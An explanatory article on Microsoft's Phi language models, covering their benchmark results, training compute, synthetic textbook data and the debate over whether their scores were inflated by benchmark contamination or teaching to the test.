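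Phi-3-mini beat GPT-3.5 at arithmetic and came close on MMLU, but it was more than 20 points behind on TriviaQA. Size can't be the whole reason, because even Phi-3-medium scored slightly lower on TriviaQA than Mistral-7B, which has half as many parameters. Microsoft had given up some factual knowledge in exchange for skill at other tasks. That is a sensible trade for many uses, especially if the model can look facts up, but the claim that Phi-3-mini was as good as GPT-3.5 was true only of certain abilities.

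Microsoft also noticed that some scores improved much less between 7 and 14 billion parameters than between 3.8 and 7 billion. On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers fell from 17.5 percent at 3.8 billion parameters to 10.4 percent at 7 billion, but only to 9 percent at 14 billion. Microsoft suggested that the data mixture wasn't yet right for a model of 14 billion parameters. Another reason may be that Phi-3-small (7 billion) trained on 4.8 trillion tokens, nearly 50 percent more than Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), while Phi-3-medium (14 billion) trained on no more than Phi-3-small.

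### What did the training cost?

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens seen. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the network makes its prediction, and about four more while the training program works out how to adjust that parameter. Repeated tokens count each time, so eight passes over a text take eight times as much computation as one. Phi-1 took about 6 × 1.3 billion × 50 billion, or 4 × 10²⁰ operations.

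| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ |
| Llama-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² |

From Phi-1 to Phi-3-mini, the number of parameters roughly tripled, but training computation grew about 190-fold. Phi-3-mini is about half the size of Llama-7B, yet it was trained on more than three times as much text, with nearly twice as much computation.

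The group at first claimed savings in model size, data and computation. Javaheripi presented Phi-1.5 as comparable in language to models ten times larger that had trained on thirty times more data. Li and colleagues put its training at 1,500 GPU-hours, against more than 80,000 for Llama-7B. By 2024 the models were still small for their scores, but they no longer saved data or computation. The table also leaves out the resources used to produce the synthetic text and to train the models that wrote it.

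Microsoft claims that Phi-3 departed from the usual scaling laws. Its technical report supports this with a plot of MMLU errors against model size for four Phi models and the Llama-2 family. The Llama-2 models were all trained on the same data, but Phi-3-small was trained on 32 times as many tokens as Phi-1.5, so the plot can't separate the benefit of better text from the benefit of much more training.

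A smaller model is still worth having because it needs less memory and less computation for every token it generates. Developers pay for training once, but they pay to run a model every time someone uses it, so a company that expects millions of requests may do well to train a small model for far longer than would otherwise make sense.

Bubeck took the same view in 2024, telling Turing Post that there was room for both small and large models. He said small models suited applications that call a model millions of times and can tolerate a few errors, and those in which private data must stay on the device. In the same interview, Eldan said there was "definitely still a gap" between small and large models.

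That October, Bubeck left Microsoft for OpenAI, as Bass reported in *Microsoft artificial intelligence VP Bubeck to join OpenAI* (2024). Microsoft said he was leaving to further his work towards AGI, according to a statement in Silicon Republic's *Microsoft VP of AI research leaves to join OpenAI*. Eldan later joined OpenAI too.

### Later research on synthetic text

Other researchers have since tested the idea with methods and data that they describe more openly. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs, goes further than Phi by using only synthetic text. Its public dataset gave better results than filtered web pages for the same amount of computation. The models were small, like Phi's. The largest had 13 billion parameters but used only about 1 billion for each token.

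Synthetic text helps with some skills more than others. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of using a language model to rewrite web pages. The rewritten text improved scores for knowledge and reading comprehension, but it did worse than ordinary web text on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of practical know-how about physical objects. Phi-1.5 also gained nothing on HellaSwag from its synthetic text. Perhaps explanatory writing leaves out much of the everyday detail that such questions depend on.

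Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, studied textbooks specifically. They built a program that produced 686,000 textbooks by gathering source passages on more than 15,000 subjects, planning a table of contents for each book and having a language model write the sections from the sources. They then trained a partly trained model on another 200 billion tokens of text, 8 percent of them from books, and varied only the books. Replacing ordinary textbooks with synthetic ones raised the average score on 28 benchmarks by 1.09 points.

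Almost all of that gain depended on keeping each book whole. When Tao and colleagues presented every section of the same text as a separate document, the average fell by 1.02 points, to about the same level as with ordinary books. Rewriting source documents one at a time did no better. In this experiment, then, a textbook style helped very little unless the text was also structured as a textbook. The full gain was small, though books were also a small part of the mixture. Writing the textbooks took about 20,000 GPU-hours, while each of the main training runs took roughly 18,000 on faster chips.

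Developers of large models have drawn opposite conclusions about synthetic text. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, with more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens produced for the dataset. According to *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft's own AI division used no text from language models in pre-training, the long first stage, for a reasoning model it introduced in June 2026. It also tried to remove AI-generated writing from the text it collected. The developers argued that a model that learns by imitating other models is harder to steer and less robust when they later train it by trial and reward. The base model, MAI-Base-1, was trained on over 33 trillion tokens and uses about 35 billion parameters for each one. By the same formula, its training took more than ninety times as much computation as Phi-3-mini's.

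Its successor, MAI-Base-2, is larger still. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had trained it for 38 days on 16,000 GPUs. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token. By Microsoft's measurements, it is at least six times more compute-efficient than MAI-Base-1, and the company used part of that gain to make the model bigger.

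## Were the scores inflated by contamination or by teaching to the test?

A test score can overstate a model's ability in several ways, and the argument over Phi often failed to distinguish them. The training text may contain the test questions themselves or reworded versions of them. Either is like a teacher cheating by handing out the exam in advance. Or the text may contain no test questions but a lot of practice on the test's topics and style of question. This is like drilling a class on past papers, which isn't cheating but may still make the pupils look better at the subject than they are.

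Each possibility leaves different evidence. Anyone who has the training text can find copied questions with a simple search, and an outsider can give the model the start of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Paraphrased questions can be found with a search that compares meanings. Without the training text, an outsider can test the model on fresh questions of the same kind, where a model that has memorized the old ones should do worse. Drilling is the hardest to detect because there is no match to find and a well-drilled model also does well on fresh questions of the same kind, so it shows only when the kind of question changes.

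### Why matching words is not enough

Developers usually check for contamination by looking for runs of identical words, as Gunasekar and colleagues did first for Phi-1. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how easily a rephrased question can pass this check. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". They had a language model reword the whole problem, so that the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", and kept only versions that the word search missed. Then they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models on whole test sets reworded this way.

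Training on paraphrased test questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on GSM8K and from 54.8 to 85.9 percent on MMLU. A related model for code went from 36.0 to 81.1 percent on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67. This is a worst case, since the models saw a version of every question, and in the MMLU experiment they were trained on the set 16 times. The results show how much paraphrases can inflate scores, but not how much they inflated any real model's scores.

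Yang and colleagues also built a better search. For each test question, a program compares embeddings to find the most similar passages in the training text, and GPT-4 then checks whether any of them is a rewritten version of the question. They found rewritten versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a public set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model. So a language model asked for ordinary exercises can produce test questions without anyone intending it, which is a worry for Phi.

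Learning from GPT-4 could plausibly have inflated Phi's arithmetic scores too. The arithmetic benchmark GSM8K has a training set, which developers may use, and a separate test set. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the training set, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, and the early Phi models learned largely from GPT-4, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* by Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024). Some of the training problems are nearly identical to test problems. Yang and colleagues found a test problem in which Emil will be half his father's age and twice his brother's when he turns 24, and a training problem in which Diane will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's when she turns 30. A model could therefore learn the pattern of a test problem through GPT-4 even if its developers had removed every test question from its data. Nobody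 has shown that this happened with Phi, and people disagree about whether it would count as contamination.

### The first criticisms of Phi-1.5

The public argument began in September 2023, within days of Phi-1.5's release. Susan Zhang, an AI researcher, posted examples on Twitter in which the model solved arithmetic problems when she used the benchmark's format and failed when she changed the format slightly. She suspected that the model had been trained on the benchmark and called on Microsoft to release the training data.

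Her examples are suggestive, but there is another explanation. Small models that haven't been fine-tuned for conversation often fail after trivial changes to a prompt, and Phi-1 was sensitive to phrasing even on tasks unrelated to any benchmark. Changing the format therefore can't distinguish a model that has memorized the answers from one that has learned a skill in a single format. Changing the numbers or the story is a better test, but it requires hundreds of problems, because a few striking failures are easy to find in a model that gets more than half of GSM8K wrong.

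That same month Rylan Schaeffer, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published a parody called "Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need". It announces a tiny model named phi-CTNL (pronounced "fictional") that gets perfect scores on a range of benchmarks after training only on those benchmarks. The parody makes the fair point that a high score means little if nobody can inspect the training data, but Schaeffer presented no evidence about what was in Phi's data. Two months later, Yang and colleagues in effect ran a serious version of the experiment.

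Another critic left the question of leaks aside and asked whether Phi-1.5 was much good as a language model. The usual measure of that is perplexity, which describes how badly a text surprises a model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity is better. On the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, Phi-1.5's perplexity was on average 2.1 times that of OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model of about the same size. Phi-1.5 was competitive with OPT-1.3B only on code and on Stack Exchange questions and answers.

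This comparison favours OPT, because Meta had included parts of the Pile in its training data, while Phi-1.5 had learned mainly from text in a single clean style. The critic admitted that it was unfair to Phi, but argued that it was at least as unfair to test OPT on exam questions that Phi's training had prepared it for. That seems right. Neither comparison shows which model is better in general, and Li and colleagues published only the one that favoured Phi.

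The same critic then tried a test that should have suited Phi better, with 120 items that GPT-4 had written about internet slang. A typical item begins "In internet lingo, 'GTG' means" and expects "got to go". Falcon-RW-1B, a model of similar size trained on web pages, scored 0.228 and Phi-1.5 scored 0.158. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one, so a correct answer loses points if it goes on too long, as a textbook-trained model's might. One would also expect textbooks to leave out slang. The choice of topic matters because a model's rank can depend on whether the test's topics were covered in its training text, and Li and colleagues did not publish the list of 20,000 topics they picked for Phi-1.5's synthetic text.

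The critic's strongest argument concerned the form of the training text. Li and colleagues stressed that they had not fine-tuned Phi-1.5 to follow instructions, and compared it with other base models. Yet its download page recommended writing prompts as questions and answers, chat or code. A model is unlikely to work best with questions and answers unless it has trained on many of them. If Phi-1.5 had done so, it had in effect received instruction tuning during pretraining, while OPT had received none.

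Microsoft's later account supports this. Abdin and colleagues wrote that, in their experience with previous models, question-and-answer data contributed significantly to "mathematical reasoning and academic performance". They also listed synthetic text's resemblance to what a model will have to write when people use it as an advantage. This is a sensible and honest way to train a model, but it means that some of Phi-1.5's lead over other base models came from practice in answering questions, which the other models could have had too.

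The Phi group responded to Susan Zhang's claims at the time, and Microsoft Research returned to the subject when it announced Phi-2 that December. It acknowledged that "many public benchmarks might leak into the training data" and pointed to the study in which the group had pruned Phi-1's exercises and retrained the model. That study compared coding exercises with HumanEval, so it could not rule out contamination in the billions of tokens of new text used to train Phi-1.5 and Phi-2, and it did not cover GSM8K. Microsoft Research also said the best way to judge a model was to try it on concrete uses, but its unpublished internal tests did little to answer people who were asking to see the data.

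### New problems for an old test

The best outside evidence came from the data company Scale AI. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote all of them without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent a new one that took the same number of steps. In one GSM1k problem, a street performer breaks three guitar strings a week at $3 each, and the model must calculate the yearly cost.

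The comparison is only fair if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the researchers tried to match their difficulty. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They discarded more problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models do worse with large numbers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, hardly better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. In a timed test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, which suggests the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two models whose training text dates from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets, though one of them, GPT-2, solved almost no problems in either.

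They tested every model with two prompts. The standard one includes five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, and the alternative uses examples from elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. The labels 4k and 128k mark versions of Phi-3 that can read about 4,000 or 128,000 tokens at once.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop, in points | Drop with the alternative prompt |
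|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, 4k | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, 128k | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium, 4k | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium, 128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

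With about 1,200 problems in each set, chance can easily produce a difference of a point or two, so several of the individual drops mean little. Their consistency is stronger evidence, since all six Phi models did worse on the new problems with the standard prompt, and five of the six did with the alternative. Zhang and colleagues named Phi and Mistral as the families that most consistently overfit GSM8K, meaning that the models were fitted to that particular test. The largest drop, however, was 8 points, for the chat version of Yi-6B, and Meta's Llama-3-8B lost 5.4.

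The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference gives 8 points as the maximum. Scale AI's summary page still carries an earlier figure of 13, which people continue to quote.

The drop was nearly a sixth of Phi-1.5's score and about a ninth of Phi-2's. It reversed a comparison that Microsoft cared about. With the standard prompt, Phi-2 was slightly ahead of Llama-2-70B on the old problems but four points behind on the new ones. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, which it can't have seen, with less than a twenty-fifth of Llama-2-70B's parameters. The Phi-3 models solved between 75 and 85 percent. Whatever the models had memorized, they could clearly do grade-school arithmetic, and these results refute the claim that Phi's scores in this area were mostly leaked answers.

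Zhang and colleagues also asked whether memorization explained the drops. They measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test set, assuming that a model assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the test set higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the link was loose. The main text gives a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the link stronger. Either way, there were large exceptions. The models that assigned the test set the highest and lowest probabilities were both versions of Mixtral-8x22B, and they had similar drops. The researchers concluded that leaked questions were probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or picked whichever version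 of a model scored best on it.

However, GSM1k can't show whether Phi was drilled on this type of problem. Its makers carefully matched the new problems to the old ones, so a model that had practised on a million problems of that type would do well on both. The small drops in score put an upper limit on how much Phi gained from having seen particular questions, but they don't measure how well it reasons about anything else.

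### Looking for traces of memory

Xu and colleagues examined 31 models, including Phi-1.5 and Phi-2, for more direct signs that they had seen GSM8K. They cut off each problem and its solution at five random points and checked whether the model reproduced the next five tokens exactly. Then they had ChatGPT paraphrase the problems and repeated the test. A model that has memorized the original wording should do much better on the originals. Alibaba's Qwen-7B continued GSM8K's practice problems correctly 38.5 percent of the time and the paraphrases only 21.5 percent.

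The Phi models showed much less of this. Phi-2 scored 20.1 percent on the original practice problems and 17.2 percent on the paraphrases, and Phi-1.5 scored 17.0 and 15.6 percent. On the test problems, each scored only about half a point higher with the original wording. Phi-1.5 got all five continuations right on none of the 1,319 test problems, whereas a Qwen model of similar size did so on 223 of the practice problems.

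That result counts against contamination but doesn't rule it out, because the method can miss even extensive contamination. Another model, Aquila2-34B, had accidentally been trained on the whole GSM8K test set, and it too failed to get all five continuations right on any test problem. Its training data had evidently used a different format, because it kept predicting the words "The answer is" where the original has a row of symbols. Its perplexity did reveal the contamination. It found the original solutions far more predictable than the paraphrases, with a perplexity of 2.04 against 3.01.

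Phi-1.5 went the other way, at 4.08 for the originals and 3.75 for the paraphrases, meaning that it predicted ChatGPT's wording more easily than the test's own. It might have trained on paraphrases of GSM8K, as critics feared, or it might find everything ChatGPT writes easier to predict because it had trained on so much of it. Xu and colleagues' results on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, favour the second explanation. The original MATH solutions were more predictable than the paraphrases by 10 percent or more for most models, but by only about 2 percent for Phi-1.5. Compared with other models, then, Phi-1.5 leaned towards ChatGPT's wording about as much on MATH as on GSM8K, although Microsoft had never advertised a MATH score for it. This inference from their tables makes it less likely that Phi-1.5 trained on paraphrased test questions, but doesn't rule it out.

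### Phi-4 and a competition it could not have seen

Phi-4, which Microsoft introduced in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens of mostly synthetic text. Its report discusses contamination much more openly than the earlier ones did. Abdin and colleagues said they had improved their method for removing test questions from the training data, but admitted that searches for matching words do not catch rephrased questions, "which leaves some uncertainty about the true extent of generalization".

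Microsoft's team therefore tested Phi-4 on new questions from the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions. More than 150,000 students enter these contests each year, and they are the first round of selection for the US Mathematical Olympiad team. The papers appeared after Microsoft had collected all of Phi-4's training data, and the team ran the test only after choosing the final model's settings. They ran Phi-4 on each of the four papers 100 times and averaged the scores. It beat models of its own size and some much larger ones, but not the new models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One of these, QwQ, averaged 124.5 points out of 150, using four times as many tokens as Phi-4.

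This test nearly rules out leaked questions, copied or paraphrased, as the reason for Phi-4's skill at competition mathematics, and it is the kind of test Phi's critics had been requesting since 2023. It doesn't cover other subjects. Like GSM1k, it also can't rule out teaching to the test, since Microsoft had collected tens of millions of problems with solutions for Phi-4's training and the new competition resembles earlier ones.

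The results are less flattering on other kinds of questions. Microsoft's team wrote original questions for PhiBench, a private benchmark that includes tasks such as finding the error in a proof or debugging a program. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions about matters such as format. GPT-4o was Phi-4's teacher model.

| Benchmark | Phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
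|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 80.4 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| GPQA | 56.1 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 50.6 |
| HumanEval | 82.6 | 72.1 | 86.2 | 90.6 |
| PhiBench | 56.2 | 49.8 | 58.7 | 72.4 |
| IFEval | 63.0 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 84.8 |

Phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on MATH and GPQA but trailed it by 16 points on PhiBench. The team had used PhiBench to choose Phi-4's data and settings, which should have given Phi-4 an advantage over GPT-4o on that test. The gap doesn't prove that the public scores are inflated, since PhiBench covers a wider range of skills and Phi-4 may really be better at the narrower set tested by MATH and GPQA. But one would expect such a gap from a model whose training concentrated on questions with short, checkable answers.

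Microsoft's explanation of Phi-4's low IFEval score supports the same conclusion. Abdin and colleagues wrote that their synthetic data had not emphasized following instructions, and that the score "could be significantly improved with targeted synthetic data". They were probably right. If a developer can raise a weak score by generating more text of the right kind, then a model's high and low scores partly reflect which kinds of text the developer chose to generate. Whether this is teaching or teaching to the test depends on how far the skill extends beyond the questions that measure it, which seems to vary by skill for Phi-4.
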